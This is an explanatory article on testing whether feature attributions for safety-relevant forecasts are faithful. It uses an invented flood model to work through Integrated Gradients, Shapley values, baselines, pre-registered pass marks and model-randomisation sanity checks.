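# Testing the explanation of a safety-relevant forecast before reporting it as true

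## Forecasts, attributions and what it means for an explanation to be true

A safety-relevant forecast is a prediction that people act on, before the outcome is known, to prevent physical harm. Common examples are forecasts of flood peaks, storm tracks, grid failures and a hospital patient's overnight decline. Machine-learning models now make many of these forecasts, and the software around them often adds an explanation that lists the inputs that drove the forecast and gives each one's share as a number or a phrase. Whether the explanation is true is a separate question from whether the forecast is right, and it comes up earlier, before the outcome is known.

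A duty officer has to decide whether to trust a flood forecast, override it or act on it before anyone can compare it with what happened. At that point the officer has only the forecast, the model's general record and whatever explanation came with it. *Community HydroAgent* (2026) describes a flood-forecasting workflow built around language models in which a review by human forecasters comes before any warning. *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction* (2026) proposes explanations that authorities could use to audit a prediction against established hydrological knowledge before they issue a public alert.

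Explanations also affect what people do next. *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes work with Korea's National Institute of Meteorological Sciences on a model that predicts rain one to six hours ahead. The forecasters wanted to see which parts of the radar picture held the precursors of a growing storm, so that they could watch those places more closely. A wrong explanation would direct their attention to the wrong place. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses about a tool that gives up to eight hours' warning of a patient's decline. Most of them would treat an explanation as a prompt to review the patient.

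The evidence that explanations improve decisions is mixed. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose diagnostic accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's prediction, and to only 88.5% with both a prediction and an explanation. When surgeons changed a decision because of the explanation, the change was wrong 31% of the time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another 2026 review, cites a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones, but it also links over-reliance to explanations that clinicians found highly reassuring.

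### An invented flood forecast

A small model makes the rest easier to follow. It is invented, and so are all its numbers; no river authority uses it. It forecasts the rise of a river at a town, in metres, from four inputs:

f = 0.2 + 0.9U + 0.6RS + 0.05T

U is the river level upstream, R is rain, S is soil wetness and T is temperature. Each has its own scale, on which 0 is the value on a quiet day, when the upstream river is at its usual level, there is no rain, the soil is dry and the temperature is normal for the season. Tonight U = 1, R = 2, S = 1 and T = −1, so the model forecasts 0.2 + 0.9 + 1.2 − 0.05 = 2.25 metres. On a quiet day it would forecast 0.2 metres.

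An attribution gives each input a score for how much it raised or lowered one forecast relative to a baseline. Researchers call this local attribution because it concerns a single forecast rather than the model's behaviour in general. The baseline is a reference input that represents the absence of information, here the quiet day with all four inputs at 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify using a baseline on the grounds that people assign blame to a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it.

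So the attribution has to divide 2.05 metres, the difference between 2.25 and 0.2, among the inputs. Upstream level and temperature have their own terms, which contribute 0.9 and −0.05 metres respectively. The remaining 1.2 metres, from 0.6RS, is harder to assign. In this model, rain on dry soil adds nothing and neither does wet soil without rain, so the 1.2 metres comes from the two together, but a list with one number per input has to divide it between them somehow.

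### Two ways to share out a forecast

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and his co-authors introduced, divides it by walking from the baseline to the actual input. All the inputs move together along a straight line. At each point on the way the method takes the slope of the forecast with respect to one input, meaning how fast the forecast changes as that input alone changes. It averages the slope over the whole walk and multiplies by the distance that the input travelled. With x for the actual input, b for the baseline and α for the fraction of the walk completed:

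IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ at the point b + α(x − b)) dα

For rain, the slope at any point is 0.6 times soil wetness. Soil wetness rises from 0 to 1 along the walk, so the average slope is 0.3. Rain changes by 2 units, and multiplying that by the average slope gives 0.6. The same calculation works for the other inputs.

| Input | Tonight | Baseline | Average slope | Score (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
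| Upstream level U | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rain R | 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Soil wetness S | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Temperature T | −1 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Sum | | | | 2.05 |

The scores sum to the forecast minus the baseline forecast. This property is called completeness. Integrated Gradients always has it if the model is smooth enough to have slopes almost everywhere, because the total change along any walk is the sum of the changes each input contributes. Cruder methods lack it, such as multiplying each input by the slope at tonight's values, with no walk. That method gives rain and soil wetness 1.2 metres each, and its scores total 3.25 metres because it counts the joint term twice.

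For a real neural network, software approximates the integral by adding up slopes at a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 points are usually enough to bring the sum within 5% of the right total. They advise developers to check that the scores add up to that total, and to use more points if they don't. This is an easy way to check the arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether the division among the inputs is sensible.

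The Shapley value takes another route to the division. It comes from game theory, where it shares the winnings of a team among its members. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give it in its most readable form. Let the inputs arrive one at a time, in some order, and note how much the forecast changes as each one arrives; then average over every possible order. With n inputs:

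φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders of [v(inputs before i, together with i) − v(inputs before i)]

Here v is the forecast when only some of the inputs have arrived. In the simplest version, those inputs take their actual values and the rest stay at the baseline. Four inputs can arrive in 24 orders. In 12 of them, rain comes before soil wetness and adds nothing; in the other 12, it comes after and adds 1.2 metres. Rain's average contribution is 0.6 metres, the same as before, and the other scores also match the table.

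The two methods agree on this model, but they don't always. Sundararajan and his co-authors give an example where they differ: a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, since it alone sets the output. The Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and his co-authors call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

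The methods also differ in how much computation they need. An exact Shapley calculation needs the forecast for every subset of the inputs, so it suits models with few inputs. *Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations* (2026) computes it exactly for canal gauges in Miami-Dade, Florida, where three drivers make only eight subsets. Beyond about 20 inputs, exact calculation is generally impractical, and analysts sample the orders in which inputs are added.

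Mathematicians have tried to settle the choice of method by listing properties that any fair division should have and proving that only one method has them all. The original claims that Integrated Gradients was the only such method had counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) later gave four sets of properties, each of which singles it out within a class of methods. Such theorems help an analyst see what a method assumes, but they cannot show that its output answers a duty officer's question. Impossibility results also limit what any attribution method can guarantee.

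### What changes when the baseline changes

Suppose an analyst explains the same flood forecast against a different baseline, a dry day on soil already as wet as tonight's. U, R and T start at 0, but S starts at 1. The baseline forecast is still 0.2 metres because there is no rain, which leaves the same 2.05 metres to divide among the inputs. But soil wetness is now the same in the baseline as it is tonight, so it scores 0, and rain is credited with the full 1.2 metres.

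Both lists are correct. The first compares tonight with a quiet day on dry soil, and the second compares it with a rainless day on wet soil. A reader who sees "rain 1.2, soil 0" without the baseline cannot tell which comparison was made. Checking for completeness does not help, because both lists pass. Sarpong and Commey (2026) work through a similar case with two inputs multiplied together in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, and conclude that an attribution has meaning only relative to the assumptions behind it. An explanation for safety-relevant use should therefore state the baseline in words the recipient will understand.

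For a picture, the usual baseline is a black image, which represents "nothing there", although black pixels can themselves be features. The training mean is another common choice, but it can be a poor one because the average of many days may not resemble any actual day. A river has no obvious "nothing", so the analyst has to pick the comparison that the people on duty care about.

Rain's 0.6 in the table is its share of a joint effect with wet soil, but it could be misread as how far the forecast would fall without the rain. That fall would be 1.2 metres, because the wet soil would then have no effect either.

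### True of the model, the data or the world

Someone who says "the upstream level drove this forecast, and that explanation is true" could be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The claim may be about the model, in which case an explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model produced its forecast, whether or not the model is right about the world. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) splits faithfulness into two conditions that an analyst can check. The scores must predict how the forecast changes when someone changes the model's inputs, and those changes must be of a kind found in the training data. The upstream score does well on the first condition, because setting U to 0 lowers the forecast by exactly 0.9 metres. It may fail the second, because a river at its usual level after heavy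 rain on wet soil may appear nowhere in the training records, and a real model's forecast for such a day would then be extrapolation.

An explanation can be faithful even when the forecast is wrong. If the upstream gauge has silted up and reads high, the forecast of 2.25 metres may be badly wrong, but "upstream level added 0.9 metres" is still a faithful account of where the number came from. The explanation may even help someone find the faulty gauge.

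The claim may instead be about a pattern in the data. Chen and colleagues show how easily such a claim can differ from one about the model. Using survey records of 25,535 people, they trained a simple model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. One version of the Shapley value, which fills in missing inputs without regard to the known ones, gave body mass index a score of zero. Another version, which fills in missing inputs with the values the data suggest given the known ones, gave body mass index some of the credit because it is correlated with the inputs the model did use.

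Chen and his co-authors count neither version as an error. In a loan model, applicants who changed their features in the order given by the first version cut their predicted risk of default much further than those who followed the second. In a simulated search for the genes behind a drug response, the second version found more of the true genes. The first version is usually better for a warning room. Suppose a second river gauge rises and falls with the upstream one, but the flood model does not use it. An explanation that credits the second gauge describes the records well enough, but the forecast would not change if that gauge failed.

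Or the claim may be about a cause in the world, for example that holding back the water upstream would reduce flooding in the town. Most listeners take "drove" to mean this, but it is the claim that an attribution supports least. The 0.9 metres measures how the forecast changes when a number in the model changes. The effect of closing a sluice on the river depends on hydrology that the model may never have learned, and the upstream level may itself be high because of the same rain. In medicine, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of models for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), warns that a drug dose or a lactate reading can rank high because it reflects how ill the patient already is, or how doctors are treating the illness. A doctor who cut the dose because an explanation named it as a driver of the predicted death could harm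 the patient, even if the score was faithful to the model.

The Miami-Dade work examines separately whether an attribution is faithful to the forecasting model and whether it agrees with a simulator of the water system under the same query. It does not combine the two results into a single explanation score.

### Why a convincing explanation is not yet a true one

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard account of the difference in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since people will act on it. They also argue that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

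Better decisions do not show that an explanation is true either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although every highlight misdescribed the model.

In the hospital interviews, Rahman and colleagues showed clinicians a correct alert with two lists of factors from two explanation methods. The top factor on one list matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm, while nothing on the other list did. The clinicians were not much troubled as long as the alert was accurate, which is reasonable for someone who will examine the patient anyway. But the matching list agrees only with the outcome. The model may have based its alert on something else, in which case the odd-looking list could be the faithful one.

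Other odd-looking explanations deserve the same patience. In one of the Korean rainfall cases, the attribution was strongest at the edge of the radar picture, most likely because the storm was coming in from beyond the radar's range. Kim and colleagues class the result as an artefact. It is one as meteorology, but it might still describe the model accurately, since the approaching storm could show only at the edge. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, point out that a strange explanation can come from a flaw in the model or in the explanation method, and that nobody can tell which by looking at the explanation. They reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method, and about a third offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable.

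Plausibility is still worth measuring, because an explanation that nobody on the ward can follow is of little use there. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025) has clinicians rate how well an explanation matches their own understanding of the case. That rating should not replace evidence about the model.

That evidence comes from experiments on the model, which rarely give a simple yes or no answer. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will misdescribe it somewhere, and Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful the explanation is for a given task and range of inputs. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, add that the degree of faithfulness depends on the data the system receives in use. For example, an explanation of an animal recogniser that overlooks marsupials would do little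 harm among North American wildlife but would often be wrong in Australia. Similarly, testing an explanation of a flood forecast on autumn rain floods may reveal little about how faithful it is for a spring snowmelt.

Analysts mostly test explanations with three kinds of experiment. In a randomisation test, an analyst replaces the model's learned weights with random ones and checks whether the explanation changes. In a stability check, the analyst repeats the explanation after a change that should not affect it and measures how much it changes. In a deletion test, the analyst removes inputs in the order the explanation ranks them and measures how much the forecast changes.

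## Fixing the claim and the test plan in advance

An experiment can refute the claim "rain drove this forecast" only if someone has first specified what the claim predicts. Otherwise, two analysts could test it on the flood example and reach opposite answers. One sets rain to 0, leaves the other inputs alone and sees the forecast fall by 1.2 metres. Doing the same to the upstream level lowers the forecast by only 0.9 metres, so rain looks like the main driver. The other analyst keeps one input at tonight's value and sets the rest to their quiet-day values. When only the upstream level is kept, the model forecasts 1.1 metres, about half of tonight's figure. When only rain is kept, it forecasts 0.2 metres, the same as on a quiet day, so rain seems to explain nothing.

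Neither analyst has made a mistake. Removing an input shows whether the forecast depends on it, and keeping only that input shows whether it is enough on its own. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that standard measures of these two properties can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that an explanation does not by itself specify what it claims. A reader can take a list of scores as a prediction of how far the forecast would move, as a ranking, or only as a selection of the inputs that matter. The analyst has to choose one reading, then decide which altered inputs to try, what response counts in the explanation's favour and how to combine the results.

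Many people who use explanations never plan a test of them. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explanation methods. Of these, 44.1% had trouble because they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it.

### What the claim has to name

A weather or river model usually produces many numbers, while most attribution methods explain one number at a time. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast Lorenz-63, a system of three equations that weather scientists use as a simple example of chaos. When they added up each input's scores across all three outputs, y ranked as the most important input. The separate scores showed that y mattered largely through its effect on a single output,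 z. Combined scores for a flood model could mislead in the same way if the upstream level dominated the three-hour forecast and rain dominated the twelve-hour one. The claim should therefore name the place, lead time, variable and unit, such as the rise at the town gauge six hours from now, in metres.

Readers need to know the unit to interpret the scores. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) recommends that an explanation of a numerical prediction use the same unit as the prediction. For a model that outputs a probability, the plan should specify whether the scores are in percentage points or log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because the same number means different things on the two scales.

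An explanation of a prediction accounts for how it differs from the prediction for a baseline input. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, explained one prediction against four baselines to show how much the result depends on this choice. Their network estimated a global mean temperature of 15.4°C from a simulated map of 2022. With a map of zeros as the baseline, the credit went mainly to the tropics and subtropics. With the average for 1850–1880, for which the network gave 14.1°C, it went mostly to land and mid-latitude oceans. With 2025, at 15.7°C, the scores were small and summed to −0.3°C. With the end of the century, most of the globe's scores were negative.

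Some methods have a built-in baseline that isn't shown to the user. Higgs and colleagues point out that multiplying each input by its slope amounts to a comparison with an input of all zeros. If the software has first rescaled the data in the usual way, zero means the average state. The plan should record the baseline even when the user can't choose it.

It should also say whether the scores keep their signs. On a night with T = −14, temperature would score −0.7 metres in the flood model. Ranking by absolute size would put temperature above rain, which scores 0.6, even though the cold lowered the forecast. Dropping signs can also make methods look more alike than they are. In the Lorenz-63 work, the correlation between two families of methods was between −0.08 and 0.02 for signed scores but reached 0.35 for absolute scores.

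### Inputs that move together

Scoring rain and soil wetness as one group avoids having to divide their joint 1.2 metres between them. Correlated inputs also need grouping, because the weight each one gets can vary between training runs. Forecasting models often take the same measurement at several past times, called lags. Suppose the flood model took two upstream readings an hour apart, both equal to 1 tonight. One training run might give the newer reading a weight of 0.6 and the older one 0.3, and another might do the reverse. The two models make the same forecast whenever the readings agree, so the training data give little reason to prefer either. Their explanations rank different readings first, though each is faithful to its own model. The group "upstream level" scores 0.9 metres in both.

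Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a general version of this. When inputs are strongly correlated (collinear), no ranking of their importance can be faithful to each model, stay the same under retraining and order every input. Training can produce equally good models that rely on two such inputs in opposite orders, so a ranking that orders every input and is faithful to each model has to change between them. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their result concerns importance averaged over many predictions, but the two river readings show how the same thing can happen to the explanation of one forecast.

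Pizarroso Gonzalo (2026), in *Collinearity-aware Explainability for Time-series Forecasting*, tested grouping lags on synthetic series with known drivers. The study used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and two neural networks for sequences, an LSTM and an Informer. Rankings of single lags were unstable under small refits in all three. Scoring whole blocks of lags made the rankings more repeatable. For tree models, Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, rose by up to 0.23.

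The deletion results matter more for a test plan. Removing a handful of top-ranked single lags hardly changed the models' AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random event above a random non-event. Removing a true driver's whole block of lags lowered it substantially. An analyst who deleted only single lags might have concluded that the explanation listed inputs the model did not need, when in fact the neighbouring lags carried nearly the same information. The gain from grouping may differ in size on a real river, but neighbouring readings will be redundant there too.

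Grouping also keeps the altered inputs believable. Lowering one hour's river level while the hours on either side stay high creates a record that no river would produce. Higgs and colleagues suggest changing physically coherent groups of variables, which they call "super-features". Pizarroso Gonzalo applied the same idea to shuffling by moving blocks of consecutive times rather than single values. This gave more conservative estimates of how much a model relied on each driver, and in seasonal data it sometimes changed the drivers' ranking.

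But groups can be too large. Rain, soil wetness and upstream level all rise in the same storm. A single group of all three would pass almost any test, but the duty officer would learn from it only that the weather drove the forecast. The loan-refusal procedure that Shanklin and colleagues examine follows a sensible rule, which is to group related inputs into factors the lender can give the applicant as reasons. For a river, that probably means one group per gauge or physical quantity, with a note of any groups that remain strongly correlated.

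### Pass marks, and why they come first

A claim can fail only if someone has said what failure looks like. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complain that work on explanations seldom states concrete null and alternative outcomes. For tonight's forecast, a full entry might look like this:

| Choice | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | The version in use tonight |
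| Output | Rise at the town gauge, six hours ahead, in metres |
| Baseline | Quiet day: usual river level, no rain, dry soil, normal temperature |
| Inputs | Rain with soil wetness; upstream level; temperature |
| Scores | Signed |
| Claim | Rain with soil wetness raised the forecast more than any other group |
| Pass | The group ranks first in at least 19 of 20 reruns; setting it to the baseline lowers the forecast by at least 0.5 metres, and by more than setting any other group does |
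| Fail | Any other result |

The pass marks, like the river, are invented. A real team would replace the half metre with a figure based on its own decisions, for instance the difference between the river level at which it would close a road and the level at which it would evacuate a street. It would also run a control, such as deleting the groups in random order, to see how well an uninformative explanation can score.

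On these terms the claim passes the deletion part, because replacing rain and soil wetness lowers the forecast by 1.2 metres, while replacing the upstream level lowers it by 0.9. But suppose the analyst had used replacement values from an average autumn day, when the river is at its usual level, rain is 1 and the soil is already wet. Replacing rain and soil wetness would then lower the forecast by only 0.6 metres, replacing the upstream level would still lower it by 0.9, and the claim would fail. Both sets of replacement values are defensible, so an analyst who tries both before choosing one can get either result.

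The same thing happens with real models. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared three attribution methods on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They replaced pixels in the order each method ranked them and scored the method by how quickly the classifier's output fell, with lower scores better. The ranking changed between two common replacements. With uniform noise, the Saliency method came first with 20.23 and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) came last with 25.19. With blurred pixels, LRP came first with 19.31 and Saliency scored 22.96.

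They then searched 18 combinations of what replaced the pixels, how many pixels were replaced at a time and how the scores were normalised. On a set of pneumonia images, they could find settings that ranked any of the three methods first, but on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Saliency ranked first whichever method they tried to favour.

Their remedy is to rank the methods under every setting and average the ranks. With M methods and a set A of settings, a method's score is

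r = (1/|A|) × Σ over settings a in A of [rank under a]/M

where rank 0 goes to the lowest score, which in this test is the best. On MNIST, LRP averages 0.22, Kernel SHAP (a way of estimating Shapley values) 0.37 and Saliency 0.41, so the winner under uniform noise finishes last. Across all four datasets LRP and Kernel SHAP are nearly level, at 0.29 and 0.31, and the ranks vary widely between settings.

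Averaging over settings makes it harder to get a preferred result by choosing the setting, but it takes a lot of computing, and someone still has to choose which settings to include. It also weights every setting equally, whereas a warning centre may have a good reason to prefer one. A centre would probably do better to name one main setting in advance, chosen to match the duty officer's question, and check whether the conclusion holds under the others.

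The model should also be fixed in advance. *X Hacking* (2024) describes how someone could search through models that predict about equally well, varying the data transformations or the treatment of missing values, until the Shapley scores show the desired result. Each choice would look reasonable by itself. An analyst could also do something similar in good faith. In a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 26.5% of respondents said it was unclear how to choose a method's parameters, and an analyst with no reason to prefer one value may well stop at the first that gives a sensible picture.

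Safety testing of AI models has a similar problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models, calls for developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered that interpretation beforehand, in public or with a credible third party. Staff on flood duty can't draft such a document in the middle of the night, but the centre can write the plan before the flood season, with a rule for filling in the date and the top-ranked group. If an entry proves unworkable, the team can change it, date the change and treat existing results as exploratory when applying the new entry to them.

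### The order of testing

The randomisation test comes first because it can reject a method. An explanation that stays the same when the model's weights are random cannot depend on what the model learned, so there is little point in examining tonight's list. The test concerns the method and the model more than any particular storm, so the centre can run it before the season starts. The plan should include the number of randomised models and the measure of similarity between explanations.

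The analyst next reruns the explanation with the same model, forecast and settings. Suppose software estimates the Shapley values of the four separate flood inputs by adding them in ten random orders. If soil wetness is added before rain in seven of those orders, rain scores 0.84 metres and soil wetness 0.36. If that happens in only four orders on the next run, rain scores 0.48 and soil wetness 0.72. The two runs rank the inputs differently, so a deletion test would have no settled order to follow. Before deleting anything, the analyst should sample more orders or score the two inputs as a group. For Integrated Gradients, the equivalent precaution is to check that the calculation has converged.

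Deletion then tests the claim about the forecast. It comes after the reruns because a poor result is hard to interpret if the ranking still changes from run to run. The explanation might be wrong about the model, or the analyst might have tested a ranking that arose by chance from sampling.

Refits come last, and only some claims need them. The claim "Rain and wet soil drove tonight's forecast" is about the model in use, so it can still be true if a refitted model relies on something else. The centre needs refits to claim that models trained on these records generally rely on rain and wet soil. Refits also usually take the most computation of any test, because each one means training the model again.

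## Randomising the model to see whether the explanation depends on what was learned

A program that ranked the inputs by how far they had moved from their quiet-day values would produce the same ranking for a model that had learned nothing about rivers. Tonight it would put rain first, because R is 2 while the other three inputs have each moved by 1, and a duty officer who knows the river might find that convincing.

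Some explanation methods may work rather like this program. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two tests to detect them. The parameter randomisation test randomises the model's weights, while the data randomisation test retrains the model from scratch on records with shuffled outcomes. In both cases the resulting model has not learned the real task, so its explanation should differ from the original model's.

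### The procedure

To run the parameter test on a flood model, an analyst would:

1. Choose a set of past forecasts and explain each one twice with the trained model, to see how closely two runs of the same explanation agree.
2. Copy the model and replace the copy's weights with fresh random draws, from the distribution that supplied its starting weights before training.
3. Check that the copy's forecasts no longer resemble the original's.
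4. Explain the same output for the same inputs, with the same baseline and settings.
5. Measure how similar the two models' explanations are.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with other random seeds, and compare the random models' explanations with one another too.

The method fails if the trained and random models' explanations agree about as closely as two runs on the trained model.

Replacing every weight at once is the simplest way to do step 2. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised the layers in a cascade, starting at the output layer (the top of the network) and working down towards the inputs, and comparing again after each layer. Later researchers have worked from the bottom up. An analyst can also randomise a single layer to see whether the explanation depends on it.

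The result can depend on the measure of similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image model with built-in explanations and compares those explanations before and after full randomisation in 28 cases. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists in the same proportions, was 0.963, as if almost nothing had changed. Yet the rank correlation was −0.163, and the top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 or so expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps, whatever they rank first. The paper calls Integrated Gradients the most clearly sensitive method on all four of its measures, but that method's overlap was 0.225, more than twice the chance level, which is hard to reconcile with the claim.

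### One random flood model, and then many

Suppose the random draw replaces the flood model's weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.05 with −0.3, 0.1 and 0.7. The scores for tonight, calculated as before, are:

| Input | Trained model (metres) | Random model (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream level U | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Rain R | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Soil wetness S | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Temperature T | −0.05 | −0.7 |
| Sum | 2.05 | −0.8 |

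The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists is 0.64 with the signs kept and −0.73 with them dropped. The rank correlations are 0.33 and −0.33, respectively. An analyst could therefore report that much of the explanation had survived or that it had reversed, depending on whether they kept the signs.

Neither report would mean anything. If the three weights are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on 0, about a quarter of random models will have a signed correlation of 0.64 or more with the trained model, and another quarter will have −0.64 or less. The average over many draws is 0, but one draw on four inputs is not enough to reveal that. Correlations usually vary less between draws when there are thousands of inputs, but a warning centre loses that advantage if it groups its inputs into half a dozen physical quantities.

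Some similarity is also built into the model. Rain and soil wetness enter the forecast only as a product, so they tie in both columns and would tie under any weights. Comparing the random models with one another shows how much of the pattern comes from the model's form and tonight's inputs. *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with five random versions of a weather model. If the trained and random models all give similar explanations, the method's output does not depend on the weights. If the random models agree with one another and the trained model differs from them, the method passes, because training has changed the explanation. The method also passes if no two models agree, because each set of weights then has its own explanation.

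*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the case for many random models more formally. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and, with the standard analysis of the time, found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions. The paper proposes running the whole explanation procedure on B random models and calculating

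p = (1 + number of random models that score at least as high as the trained one)/(B + 1)

where the score is any measure of how well an explanation fits its own model. The smallest possible p is 0.048 with 20 random models and 0.0099 with 100, so anyone working to the usual 5% threshold needs about 20.

The paper also shows what can go wrong without randomised controls. A simple classifier trained to read the sentiment of film reviews from the internal states of BERT, a language model, did much better than guessing at every layer. But its results were statistically indistinguishable at every layer from those for 100 randomly re-initialised copies of BERT.

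For attributions, the paper suggests a score based on how well they correlate with the actual effects of changing each input. In the trained flood model, setting the inputs to their quiet-day values one at a time lowers the forecast by 0.9, 1.2, 1.2 and −0.05 metres, and these effects correlate with the attributions at 0.82. In the random model, the effects are −0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and −0.7 metres, and the correlation is above 0.99. The random model scores higher because a faithful method describes a random model faithfully too. A large p on this score would therefore not be evidence against the method. It is better here to measure how similar the explanations are.

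### Shuffled targets, and models made of trees

In the data randomisation test, the analyst pairs each night's inputs with the river's rise on some other night, trains the same kind of model on these mismatched pairs, and compares its explanations with the original model's. Adebayo and colleagues give the example that if an explanation of a CT scan stayed the same after someone assigned the diagnoses at random, it could not have been explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

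A large neural network can memorise shuffled records. In "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps", networks reached more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled training labels but did no better than chance on new images. The flood model could not memorise shuffled records because it has only four numbers to fit. Given enough of them, training would push its three input weights towards 0, and it would forecast roughly the average rise every night. The attributions would then be tiny and their order due to chance, so the analyst should compare the sizes of the scores as well as the ranking.

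Tree ensembles have no weights to re-initialise. Each tree consists of splits, such as whether the upstream level is above 0.7, and a value at the end of each branch. Retraining on shuffled targets works for them without adaptation. For a test closer to the parameter test, an analyst could shuffle the end values among the branches. But this would keep the splits that training chose because they helped to predict the outcome, so a fully random tree needs random splits as well.

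With random forests, the analyst can avoid repeated retraining. *Scalable and Efficient Hypothesis Testing with Random Forests* (2019) trains one forest on the original data and another on data in which certain inputs no longer relate to the outcome, then repeatedly swaps the trees' predictions between the two to test whether those inputs improve accuracy. The idea should carry over to explanations, because a forest's Shapley values are the averages of its trees' Shapley values. The analyst would explain each tree once, swap trees between the forests many times, and check whether the two forests' explanations differ more before swapping than after. This method does not suit boosted trees, because each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it.

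### Guided Backpropagation and the edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues ran their tests on Inception v3, a large image classifier trained on ImageNet, and on smaller networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. The simplest method they tested was the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each pixel. Grad-CAM scores coarse regions of the picture using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation also calculates a gradient, but discards negative values as it works back through the network, which makes the resulting picture cleaner.

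The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers randomised the weights. The Guided Backpropagation maps did not change however much of the network was random, and barely changed when the researchers randomised single layers. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps. When the researchers trained the model on shuffled labels, the gradient maps again changed substantially. The Guided Backpropagation maps also changed visibly, but they still gave positive scores to most of the handwritten digit, so a reader could easily have mistaken them for sound explanations.

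For comparison, the researchers ran an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image and involves no trained model, on the same pictures. Its output looked very similar to that of the methods that failed. They found a possible cause in a network with a single convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the neighbouring units are active. The pattern of active units differs between edges and uniform patches, so edges appear in the explanation whatever the network has learned.

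Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. In one picture, the outline of a bird was still recognisable after several blocks of the network had been randomised, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. But when the scores kept their signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

### Signs, zeros and the size of the input

An earlier workshop paper by the same team, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported that random networks produce explanations much like those of trained ones. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, argued that for their method the finding came from ignoring whether each pixel's score was positive or negative, and from counting pixels that score zero in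 any network.

The flood model shows how this can happen. Suppose tonight's temperature were normal, so that T = 0. Temperature would then equal its baseline and score 0 under any weights, so it would come last in every model's ranking when the scores are ranked ignoring their signs. In the trained model's ranking, the upstream level comes first, and rain and soil wetness tie for second. If the random draw gives the upstream level the larger weight, the rankings match and the rank correlation is 1. Otherwise it is 0.33. Half of all random models would therefore seem to have the same explanation as the trained one.

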